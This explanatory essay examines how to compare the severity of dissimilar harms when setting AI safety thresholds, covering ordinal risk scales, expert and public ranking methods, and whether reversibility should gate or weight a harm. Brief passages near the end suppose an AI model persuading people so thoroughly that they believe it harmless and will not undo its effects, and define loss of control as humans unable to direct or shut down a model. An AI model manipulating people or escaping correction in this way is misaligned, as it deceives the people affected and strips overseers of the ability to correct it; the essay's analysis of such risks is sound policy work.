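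Averaging the levels fails because they are only ranks (an ordinal scale), like the CDC's pandemic scores, and averaging is only valid if every step is the same size. The grid attack gets the higher average because it is two levels higher on cost and one level lower on deaths, but nobody has asked whether £1.95 billion of extra damage is worse than 850 extra deaths.

Any other rising numbers would record the same order. One could replace 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which follow the growth of the death bands more closely. In a weighted scheme that gives deaths 1.5 times the weight of cost, the two sets of numbers produce opposite results:

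- **With 1 to 5:** the gas attack scores 1.5 × 4 + 2 = 8, and the grid attack scores 1.5 × 3 + 4 = 8.5.
- **With 1 to 625:** the gas attack scores 1.5 × 125 + 5 = 192.5, and the grid attack scores 1.5 × 25 + 125 = 162.5.

The events, the order of the levels and the weights have not changed. A result that depends on the drafter's arbitrary choice of labels is no basis for judging which attack is worse. Weights therefore help only when the levels' values reflect how much worse each level is than the one before it.

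In its risk register, the UK Government groups some risks together to protect sensitive information and plots the average of their scores. Suppose one attack in a group would kill 20 people and another 5,000. They would score 2 and 5 for deaths, and the average of 3.5 corresponds to roughly 200 deaths. The average death toll, however, is 2,510, well within the range for a score of 5.

Averaging also understates a harm that is extreme on only one dimension. A massacre that scores 5 for human welfare and 0 on the other six dimensions would average 0.7, and so rank below a nuisance that scores 1 on all seven.

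The 2025 register combines the seven dimension scores into one rating but does not give the formula. Under the government's 2019 method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials entered their estimates in a spreadsheet and a scoring tool converted them. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions. This suggests that the overall rating is close to the highest score, though it could also be a sum in which high scores dominate.

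If the most severe consequence decides the rating, new evidence about one dimension can change it greatly. The 2025 register gave a failure of the water supply an impact of 1 (minor). The 2026 edition raised it to 5 (catastrophic), which the guide attributes to analysis that found much larger effects on essential services. AI developers should expect similar changes when they rate unfamiliar harms.

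Rating an attack by its highest score ignores its other scores. An attack that kills 190 people, seriously injures 390 and costs £900 million scores 3 in all three columns, so it is rated 3. An attack that kills 210 people and causes no other harm is rated 4. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, as in the EU's railway statistics, the first attack comes to about £3.4 billion and the second to £2.2 billion, so the attack with the lower rating is about 50% worse.

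The 2019 method could also exclude narrow harms before anyone rated them in full, because risks that scored 0 in several impact categories were unlikely to meet the minimum for inclusion. For example, a theft of medical records that damaged privacy and little else might never have entered the register.

Each cost band covers a tenfold range, so £1.1 billion and £9.9 billion of damage both score 4. But £990 million and £1.01 billion barely differ, and they score 3 and 4. The top level has no upper limit, like the Cyber Monitoring Centre's, so 1,001 deaths score the same as the more than 200,000 that Covid-19 caused in the UK.

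Wide bands are useful because nobody can predict the cost of a future disaster to the nearest million, and a logarithmic scale lets planners show a rail crash and a pandemic on one page. But the score may be less certain than it looks. UKHSA marks each score with an arrow that spans up to two levels when confidence is low, so a 3 could mean anything from 1 to 5.

For a safety threshold, it is better to use a severity table as a checklist and keep the original quantities. If the reference level is 51 deaths, an estimate of "60 to 150 deaths" is above it, while a rating of "level 3" could mean 41 deaths.

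### Severity tables made for AI

Safety researchers have built similar tools for AI, where there is much less evidence from past disasters. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how damaging each would be. They propose coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for likelihood and severity, with six Harm Severity Levels. Assessors use reference examples to choose a band and record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

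The evidence probably supports estimates only to the nearest order of magnitude. But the uncertainty grows when an assessor multiplies a severity band by a likelihood band. If a scenario would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people and has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening, the expected number of deaths is between 1 and 100. That range can help a developer decide which of ten hazards to study first, but it can't show which of two hazards is worse when their estimates are close.

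Keeping the two bands separate helps because comparing severity requires only the first. If two assessors differ by one level, they can use the recorded assumptions to find the step in the causal chain they disagree about, such as how quickly a hospital would notice corrupted records, and look for evidence about it.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, are more cautious about scales. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, is meant to help companies and governments decide which AI risks are intolerable, a question that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to address. It recommends identifying the types of harm, modeling how severe each could be, and mapping the likelihood of bad outcomes against levels of severity, but it does not recommend a standard severity scale. It also recommends qualitative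 assessments alongside the numbers, and margins of safety to allow for error.

This flexibility suits the wide range of harms they cover. An earlier draft concentrated on malicious uses of dangerous capabilities, but the final paper adds effects that build up as AI spreads through important services, such as large-scale discrimination and lasting economic disruption. Its definition of intolerable risk also includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Anchors for this kind of harm would be very hard to write, and setting a number too early might exclude it.

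The drawback is that each developer may end up with its own scale. One developer could rate discrimination against a million job applicants as severe and another as moderate. Without common anchors, an outsider could not tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what "severe" means. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds and for erring on the side of safety. The same reasoning supports publishing provisional anchors, which critics could then improve.

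Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase introduced the harm framework of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2023. It separates tangible harms, such as injury and property damage, from intangible ones, such as discrimination and privacy violations. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that might happen. An assessor can use these categories to find columns missing from a severity table, but then has to define the levels without them because they don't rank harms.

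A test on real incidents shows what happens when those levels are poorly defined. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger a response automatically. Most others must cross borders and reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) in some category of harm. The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents to see what evidence would have been available and whether each one would have met the criteria.

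The method worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It worked less well for two other cases. The first was the Grok chatbot's production of sexual deepfakes without the subjects' consent, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. The second was psychological harm to chatbot users, based on OpenAI's estimate that some 500,000 people a week showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Both cases scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, because the descriptions of the levels did not cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. The table also had no rule for adding scores across categories.

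This is the same weakness as in the attack that scored 3 in all three columns. Both incidents still appear in the results as cases to escalate. Gomez and colleagues reached that outcome by grouping many small incidents with a shared cause and judging them together. That seems the right result, but it depended on the assessors' overall judgment because the quantified levels could not produce it. Another team might have followed the levels strictly and stopped at 3.

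They trace the problem to a lack of agreed definitions, particularly for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. Nobody can score a harm without an agreed definition, and an unscored harm can't reach a threshold. Rule-makers then tend to write thresholds for harms that are easy to count. Readers can mistake the missing measurement for a finding that manipulation is less severe.

Psychological harm is the easier of the two gaps to fill, because DALYs already cover mental illness. At the global weights, about 3,500 people with severe depression for a year, or about 5,800 with moderate depression, would lose as much health as 51 people who die at 40 (2,295 DALYs). Either figure could serve as an anchor at the reference level and would be far better than leaving the cell empty, although it would cover only diagnosable illness. The Korean weight for moderate depression would lower the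 second figure to about 3,000.

Manipulation has no such measure. A campaign that changes the result of an election may make nobody ill and cost very little. Assessors could count the people it reached, the votes it changed or the years the winner stays in office, but none of these measures how bad the outcome is. The British government has had to score a similar harm, since its 2026 register adds a risk of interference in democracy. The score may help planners decide what to prepare for, but it cannot establish how many deaths would be as bad as a manipulated election.

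### When two harms seem impossible to compare

Some philosophers would object to asking whether dissimilar harms are comparably severe. Values are incommensurable if no common unit can measure them, and Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some pairs of options are not equally good even though neither is better than the other. On this view, there may be no correct exchange rate between a stolen election and a chemical attack, however much data we have.

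A common argument for this view makes one of the harms slightly worse. Suppose someone thinks a stolen election is neither more nor less bad than an attack that kills 51 people. If the two were equally bad, an attack that killed 52 would be worse than the election. But most people who found the first comparison hard would find the second just as hard. So the election and the attack don't seem to be equally bad either, and it is a mistake to look for the exact number of deaths that would be as bad as the election.

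Ruth Chang, another philosopher, accepts that such options are not better, worse or equal, but argues that they can still be comparable, in a relation she calls "parity". Others think that words like "worse" are vague. These theories explain hard cases differently, but they are all compatible with some comparisons being easy, such as that a stolen election is worse than a stolen bicycle, even if nobody can say by how much.

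To apply a safety threshold, the assessor only has to judge whether the unlisted harm is at least as bad as the reference level, not rank every harm. This is sometimes possible without a common unit. If the stolen election leads to riots that kill 60 people, the death toll alone exceeds a reference level of 51 deaths. The damage to democracy can only make the harm worse, so its exact weight doesn't matter.

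Other cases need only a rough exchange rate. At the EU railway rate, the deepfake extortion case came to 39 fatality equivalents, 12 short of 51 deaths. The 39 doesn't include what the other 199,880 victims suffered. If their harms can be added up, they make up the difference as long as the suffering of about 16,700 victims is at least as bad as one death.

| Number of victims treated as equal to one death | Fatality equivalents from the other 199,880 victims | Total | At least 51? |
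|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 139 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 20 | 59 | Yes |
| 16,700 | 12 | 51 | Borderline |
| 50,000 | 4 | 43 | No |

Someone who thinks the right rate is between 2,000 and 10,000 victims per death can answer yes without choosing a figure, but someone whose range is 5,000 to 50,000 can't answer yet. If the same campaign had ten times as many victims, with no more deaths or injuries, the total would be at least 79 even at 50,000 victims per death, and both people would answer yes. The assessor should therefore find the rate at which the verdict changes and ask whether reasonable people disagree about whether the right rate is above or below it.

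A deeper objection is that dignity and political freedom should not be traded against other goods, so weighing them against deaths is wrong even when the calculation has a clear result. One reply is that a developer under an open rule still has to decide whether to take precautions. If it refuses to compare, it will probably leave the harm off its list, which in practice treats the harm as less severe. This reply doesn't justify any particular exchange rate between harms, and a developer that uses one should say whose values it reflects.

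In cases such as the stolen election with no deaths, informed people may reject both "at least as bad as 51 deaths" and "less bad than 51 deaths". A severity table still has a cell for the score, and if an assessor enters 3 because it is the middle value, later readers will think someone made the comparison. It is more accurate to write "not comparable on present evidence" and describe how many people would lose an effective vote, for how long, and whether they could remove the winner.

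## Checking the comparison against expert and public judgment

Whoever drafts a severity table has to judge that the anchors in each row are equally bad. An assessor can test that judgment by asking other people to compare the same harms. Their answers also help in assessing harms that have no agreed measure, such as a manipulated election.

### A survey of 272 AI experts

A recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the anchors. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 were eligible to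 rate environmental harm and 163 to rate lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

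| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how accurate the forecasts are. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Both cautions concern the likelihood estimates, and the severity table has a separate problem.

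### A million deaths beside $100 billion

The table has ten columns: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy. These are the top three levels for four of them, in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (substantial) | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
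| 4 (severe) | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 (catastrophic) | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

Level 5 pairs a million deaths with $100 billion of losses, which implies $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, or 142 times as much. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, which would only reach level 4 in the first column. At lower levels, a $100 million loss counts as severe while 99 deaths count as only substantial, although the same value per death would put them at $1.4 billion.

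The financial anchor for level 5 was originally $10 billion. Six experts who tried the survey while thinking aloud found this too low, partly because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left level 4 unchanged, so a $50 billion loss now fits neither level. They concede that the anchors may not be equivalent and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

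This makes the main result hard to interpret. Experts gave one set of probabilities for each risk across all ten columns, so the ratings don't show which kind of catastrophe they had in mind. One expert explained a rating for discrimination by predicting that, even with precautions, it would be hard to keep losses below $20 billion a year and impossible to keep deaths below 100 over the five years. Losses at that rate would total $100 billion, which is catastrophic, but 100 deaths barely reach level 4.

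Experts estimated that, with precautions, environmental harm and weapons each had a 12% chance of causing catastrophe. If they were mostly thinking of money for the first and deaths for the second, the equal percentages describe outcomes of very different severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts expect many kinds of serious harm than that any two of those harms are comparably severe. Testing the anchors would require a separate study, which Saeri and colleagues recommend.

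Another result suggests that the table left something out. Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, without using the table. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 by these choices but twentieth by severity. The experts may have been reacting to risks outside their own field or cared about effects that none of the table's ten columns describes.

### Ranking risks after studying them

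A method developed at Carnegie Mellon University gives people more help with the comparison. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) describe it in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. They designed it because earlier ranking exercises described risks inconsistently and rarely checked whether the results were reproducible. The method separates facts from values. According to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, experts describe each risk in a standard summary sheet, and other people then use the sheets to rank the risks.

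*Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) compiles the evidence on ten hazards to the United States: earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes, pandemic influenza, oil spills, industrial chemical accidents, and nuclear, explosive, anthrax and cyber attacks. It describes each hazard in a four-page sheet covering the same 17 attributes, including deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event, economic damage, psychological harm and disruption of government.

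In 2012, 26 members of the public used these sheets in three workshops lasting five to six hours each:

1. Each person read the sheets and ranked the hazards.
2. Each person ranked the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculated the ranking of hazards that those priorities implied.
3. Participants compared the two rankings and considered why they differed.
4. The group discussed the hazards and agreed on a joint ranking.
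5. Each person made a final private ranking, which could depart from the group's.

Participants ranked pandemic influenza, hurricanes and earthquakes highest, and anthrax and cyberattacks lowest. The average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in the first group, from 0.44 to 0.54 in the second and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. The rise in the second group was small enough to be due to chance.

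Greater agreement could mean that people learned the facts or that they gave in to the group. People's final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first rankings, which fits either explanation. But participants reported learning at every stage and feeling free to disagree. RAND (2010) reports tests with more than 200 risk managers and 100 members of the public in four countries, and concludes that the method reliably captures people's concerns.

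The participants disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which one group ranked first and another sixth. They argued mainly about how likely it was, because they were ranking risk, not severity. An assessor who uses this method to compare severity should remove the annual averages from the sheets and tell the panel to assume that each harm has already happened.

A ranking also does not show how far apart two hazards are. Susel, Lasley and colleagues (*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, 2016) dealt with this at the US Department of Homeland Security by adding a step that turns the ranks into ratios. A safety threshold needs something similar, because an unlisted harm that ranks just below the reference level may be almost as bad or only a tenth as bad.

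### Scoring the seriousness of crimes

Criminologists have asked people directly for ratios of severity since 1964, when Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published an index of crime based on public ratings. Their technique, magnitude estimation, gives one example a score and asks people to score everything else in proportion. The largest survey to use it is the *National Survey of Crime Severity*, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985. Interviewers told 60,000 Americans that stealing a bicycle from the street scored 10 and that a crime twice as serious should score 20, with no upper limit. Each person rated 25 of 204 crimes, and the researchers converted the answers to a common scale.

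| Crime | No deaths or injuries mentioned | One death | Twenty deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building | 24.5 | 43.9 | 72.1 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes a city's water | 13.0 | 19.9 | 39.1 |

Twenty deaths scored only 1.6 times as high as one death for the bomb and twice as high for the pollution, partly because people rated the act itself as serious even if nobody died. If we subtract the score for the act alone, the ratios rise to only 2.5 for the bomb and 3.8 for the pollution. Everyone who rated the bomb that killed one person had also seen the one that killed twenty, so the small gap is not simply the result of asking different people.

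Experiments have found even weaker responses to numbers. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Respondents seem to have given more weight to the share of people saved than to the number.

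For safety thresholds, whether two harms are comparably severe often depends on their scale. But a panel asked to compare "a chemical attack" with "a mass privacy breach" may give the same answer whether the attack kills 51 people or 5,000.

The crime scores have two other weaknesses. First, they reflect blame as well as harm. A man fatally stabbing his wife scores 39.2 and a woman fatally stabbing her husband scores 27.9, although one person dies in each case. Second, how much a harm adds to the score depends on what else happened in the event. Stealing $1,000 instead of $10 from outside a building raises the score by 5.2 points, but the same difference raises it by only 3.1 in an armed robbery that puts the victim in hospital. An assessor who scores the parts of an event separately therefore needs to check the sum before trusting it.

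### Benchmarks for people and organisations

In *A Framework to Assess the Harms of Crimes*, Greenfield and Paoli (2013) try to separate harm from perceived seriousness by assessing how each loss affects whoever bears it. They judge harm to individuals by its effect on their standard of living, and harm to companies, charities and government bodies by its effect on their ability to carry out their mission.

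| Severity | Damage to a person | Damage to an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Subsistence, including loss of life | Viability |
| Grave | Minimal standard of living | Minimal ability to carry out its mission |
| Serious | Adequate standard of living | Adequate ability |
| Moderate | Enhanced standard of living | Enhanced ability |
| Marginal | Little or no effect at any level | Little or no effect at any level |

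These benchmarks can expose a bad anchor. If a privacy breach and a physical injury have the same severity rating in a table, the assessor can ask whether a typical victim of the breach loses as much of an ordinary life as a typical injured person does. The comparison uses typical victims because Greenfield and Paoli assess the effect on an average victim, treating the loss of a wallet as the same for rich and poor. This makes ratings more consistent but understates harms that fall mainly on poor people.

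The framework does not show how to compare harms to different kinds of victim, and Greenfield and Paoli say that such harms remain largely incommensurable. A cyberattack that bankrupts a company and an event that kills a person are each catastrophic for the victim, but that does not make them equally bad. Greenfield and Paoli also decline to add up harms to the same kind of victim, because they see no clear way to decide whether many small harms outweigh a few large ones.

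### Whether dread should count

People fear some hazards far more than the expected number of deaths would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people most dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and that they also worry more about hazards that are unfamiliar or poorly understood. In results he summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

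On one view, dread is a bias. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the extra road deaths in the next three months exceeded the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. A government that spends according to dread may likewise save fewer lives than it could.

Slovic thinks the public has a broader idea of risk than experts do. People may reasonably care whether victims had any choice, whether the harm is fairly distributed and whether anyone can stop it. After an attack, fear can also make people's lives worse even once the danger has passed, for example if they stop drinking safe tap water or avoid hospitals.

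The assessor can resolve part of this dispute by recording the effects of fear in the consequence profile, as illness, lost work or avoided medical care, and counting them once. The remaining question is whether 60 deaths from nerve gas are worse than 60 deaths from faulty dosing software when all other effects are equal. This is a value judgment, and a panel may decide that they are. If it does, the assessor should report the result with and without the extra weight given to the nerve gas deaths.

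The homeland security workshops suggest that dread matters less after people study the facts. About 69% of participants said they considered whether people caused a hazard and whether individuals could control their exposure, but they generally ranked these factors below deaths and severe injuries. However, several of the natural hazards they ranked highly also killed more people on average than most of the attacks, so the rankings don't clearly separate the effect of dread from the effect of death tolls.

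Dread can also distort the reference level. The phrase "chemical attack" suggests something much worse than the 51 casualties that would meet the threshold in the state AI laws. A simple remedy is to describe both harms without their causes in a first round of scoring ("60 people die over two days") and reveal the causes in a second. Any change in the scores shows how much the cause matters to the panel.

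### A protocol for a small panel

A developer can run a basic comparison in a day with a panel of perhaps nine to fifteen people. The panel should include people who might suffer the harms, and the developer's staff should not dominate it. Members read a profile of each harm's consequences, written in a common format, and assume that the harm has happened.

They then use swing weighting, which means scoring the change from none of a harm to a stated amount of it. People can't usefully answer "Is life more important than privacy?" without knowing how many deaths are being compared with how many stolen records. The standard method gives 100 points to the worst change, but for a threshold it is easier to give 100 points to the reference level and let other scores exceed 100.

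Suppose thieves use an AI model to steal and publish the medical records of 2 million people, causing ten deaths and $300 million in financial losses. The assessor sets 51 deaths at 100 points, so the ten deaths are worth about 20. Each member scores a $1 billion financial loss and the publication of the 2 million records. The financial losses in this case count for three tenths of the score for $1 billion. The table shows five members for brevity.

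| Member | Score for $1 billion | Score for the records | Total for the case | At least 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 131 | Yes |
| B | 50 | 75 | 110 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 30 | 68 | No |
| D | 30 | 50 | 79 | No |
| E | 40 | 120 | 152 | Yes |

Three checks help to catch unreliable scores:

- **Paired comparisons.** B's 75 points for the records imply that publishing them is about as bad as 38 deaths. B should therefore find 50 deaths worse than the breach and 20 deaths less bad. If B disagrees, one of the answers needs revising.
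- **Different numbers.** The assessor repeats the question with 200,000 records. A member who gives almost the same score is probably reacting to the type of harm, unless they can explain why the number matters so little.
- **The whole case.** Members compare the complete case directly with 51 deaths. If the answer contradicts their total, the separate losses may overlap or make each other worse, and adding them was a mistake.

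Members then discuss their reasons and score again in private, as in the Carnegie Mellon method. The assessor should publish both rounds of scores to help readers distinguish a large shift towards one confident speaker from a shift after someone corrects a factual error.

The average total of 108 suggests that the case just passes, but two of the five members put it well below the threshold. Saeri and colleagues reported full distributions for severity instead of declaring a consensus, and a small panel should do the same. The assessor can also identify the source of the disagreement, which here is the records. Every verdict stays the same if the members swap their $1 billion scores with each other, so better financial estimates would not settle the matter.

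C and D may doubt that many patients would suffer after the breach, or they may accept the same facts as the other panelists but care less about privacy. Evidence from earlier breaches could change their scores if they doubt the harm, but probably won't if they just care less about privacy. The published result should include the three-to-two split, the reasons on each side and how the panel was chosen, without implying that 60% of the public would agree.

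## Accounting for whether the harm can be undone

Two panel members may score the same theft of medical records differently because one expects the patients to recover within a year and the other thinks the records will circulate forever. They disagree about reversibility, which is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can restore the harmed people or systems. Several AI safety rules mention reversibility, but not all in the same sense.

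### Four meanings of "irreversible"

People call a harm irreversible in at least four situations:

- Nobody can restore a victim, such as a person who died in a gas attack.
- Nobody can rebuild a system, such as an old forest or a poisoned aquifer.
- Nobody can recall a capability after its release. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people can copy them, and the developer can't take the copies back.
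- A society loses the means to correct its course, for instance because the winner of a stolen election now controls how officials count the votes.

Every death is irreversible in the first sense, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish a nerve gas attack from a fatal fall off a ladder. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that any loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction, even the working hours someone loses by playing tennis for an afternoon. He thinks people who worry about irreversibility usually have in mind a large and lasting change for the worse. People don't take special precautions against losing a wisdom tooth, for example, even though the loss is permanent.

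He also doubts that a clear line separates reversible from irreversible harms. Foresters can regrow many lost forests at some expense, so the useful question is often how much restoration would cost. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but adds little to a trivial one.

A released capability or a lost means of correction affects severity differently, because it determines how long other harms continue. Suppose criminals use a model in a way that kills 20 people a year. If the developer withdraws the model after two years, 40 people die, fewer than the 51 used here as a reference level. If the developer cannot withdraw it because thousands of people hold copies, the death toll passes 51 in the third year and reaches 600 after thirty years.

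An assessor should also say whose control is at stake, because losses of control could differ enormously in severity. The European Commission's Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company could lose control of one model in this sense for an afternoon, while the rest of society kept every means of dealing with it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman use "control" much more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), where they call for preserving "humanity's control over its own future".

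### Reversibility as a gate

A rule can use reversibility as a gate, so that a harm must pass the test to count at all. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this with its requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". The "or" makes the gate wider than it first appears:

| | People can remedy it | Nobody can remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt immediately | Passes | Passes |
| Felt slowly | Fails | Passes |

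A harm fails the gate only if it is both slow and remediable, so whether a slow harm passes depends on what "irremediable" means. The full wording covers harms that are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". If remediation means restoring the victims, every slow harm that kills thousands of people passes, because nobody can restore the dead. The gate would then mainly exclude financial losses and injuries that heal.

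The word "inevitable" suggests a narrower meaning, in which a harm does not qualify if people could still prevent the worst of it after it had begun. A slow poison with a cheap antidote would not qualify, even though it might kill thousands if the antidote arrived late. But whether doctors would deliver the antidote in time is a question about likelihood. This interpretation can therefore exclude a harm because of a forecast about the response, before anyone has compared its severity with that of other harms.

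The main dispute has been over persuasion, which OpenAI tracked as a risk category in the first version of the framework and removed in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories. OpenAI explained that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions at a systemic or societal level, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion, though it didn't say which criterion persuasion failed.

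Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI must have dropped persuasion from the framework because it considered the harm reversible, since he could find no other technical explanation. He objected that persuasion might be impossible to undo in practice because the people who would have to undo it would themselves have been persuaded not to. The old framework's highest level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, and someone who talked to such a model might come away believing that it was harmless. Mowshowitz thinks the problem begins well below that level, and that OpenAI was considering only the "mundane and reversible" forms of persuasion that exist now.

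He accepts part of the case for the gate. He thinks people's ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out of a framework for the gravest risks. Slow harms leave time for legislators to pass laws, for courts to award compensation and for the developer to change the model. A company has limited staff for testing before release, so it makes sense to use them on harms that nobody could deal with afterwards.

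American courts use a similar gate. As Sunstein notes, a judge will refuse a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before the trial, unless the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. This is reasonable because the plaintiff still gets a trial, where the court can award money for any harm that money can repair. A gate in a safety framework is equally reasonable if someone outside the framework will deal with the harms it excludes.

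That isn't true of all slow harms. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after people inhale it. By the time the deaths appear, nobody can take the fibres out of the victims' lungs, so the time for a remedy has passed before most people notice the harm. Persuasion could weaken the remedy itself, as Mowshowitz argues. The case for excluding a slow harm is much stronger when its victims will notice it early and can still act, as workers usually can if an employer's software underpays them.

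OpenAI now addresses harmful manipulation in its governance framework because the EU Code specifies it. In August 2026 the company also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and do not alter the gate.

### Reversibility as one factor among several

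The European Commission's Code treats irreversibility as one contributing characteristic of a systemic risk. A risk has this characteristic if it creates persistent changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. Speed is a separate characteristic, so a slow harm that people can repair may still be systemic if its impact is large enough. This makes the Code better suited to a harm like persuasion.

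However, the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give reversibility. Two providers could both follow the text even if one treated a permanent harm as much worse than a temporary one of the same size and the other treated them as almost equal.

Environmental assessors have used an explicit weight since the 1990s. Pastakia and Jensen (1998), in *The Rapid Impact Assessment Matrix (RIAM) for EIA*, describe a method in which the assessor gives each effect of a project five scores:

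| Criterion | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| A1: importance | 0 (none) to 4 (national or international) |
| A2: magnitude | −3 (major harm) to +3 (major benefit) |
| B1: permanence | 2 if temporary, 3 if permanent |
| B2: reversibility | 2 if reversible, 3 if irreversible |
| B3: accumulation | 2 if single, 3 if cumulative |

A score of 1 on any of the B criteria means that it doesn't apply. The formula is:

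**Environmental score = A1 × A2 × (B1 + B2 + B3)**

Scores run from −108 to +108. Pastakia and Jensen don't claim that small differences are meaningful, so they group the scores into bands. A score from −36 to −71 is a "significant" negative impact, and −72 or lower is "major".

They tested the method on a planned landfill in Esbjerg, Denmark, for the ash from a coal-fired power station. The ash contained arsenic, chromium and other trace elements. In the cheapest design, rainwater would carry these through the embankment into the sea. This effect scored 2 for importance, −3 for magnitude and 3 on each of the B criteria:

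2 × −3 × (3 + 3 + 3) = −54

If the contamination were reversible, the score would be −48. If it were also temporary and did not accumulate, the score would be −36. Both scores fall in the same band as the original. Reducing the magnitude by one step, from −3 to −2, also gives −36, so one step of magnitude changes the score here as much as permanence, reversibility and accumulation together.

Two other effects in the same table show the consequences of this weighting. Noise near the houses scored −3 for magnitude and was permanent, but it was reversible and didn't accumulate. Leaching from the older landfills nearby scored −2 for magnitude and was permanent, irreversible and cumulative. Both had an importance of 2:

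- noise: 2 × −3 × (3 + 2 + 1) = −36
- leaching: 2 × −2 × (3 + 3 + 3) = −36

Under this formula, a noisy landfill is exactly as bad as toxic elements that build up in the sea and that nobody can remove. Pastakia and Jensen intended to limit the influence of the B criteria so that none could change the result alone. That may be suitable for choosing between landfill designs, but it is less so for judging a harm that is grave mainly because it never ends, such as the loss of free elections.

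The noise example usefully separates permanent harms from irreversible ones. A harm is permanent if it continues when nobody intervenes, and irreversible if nobody could end it by intervening. The noise is permanent because it would last as long as the landfill operated, but reversible because the owners could close the landfill. However, an irreversible effect is nearly always permanent too, so it gets the higher score twice. The method also adds and multiplies scores that are only ranks, which causes the same problems as averaging the levels in a risk register.

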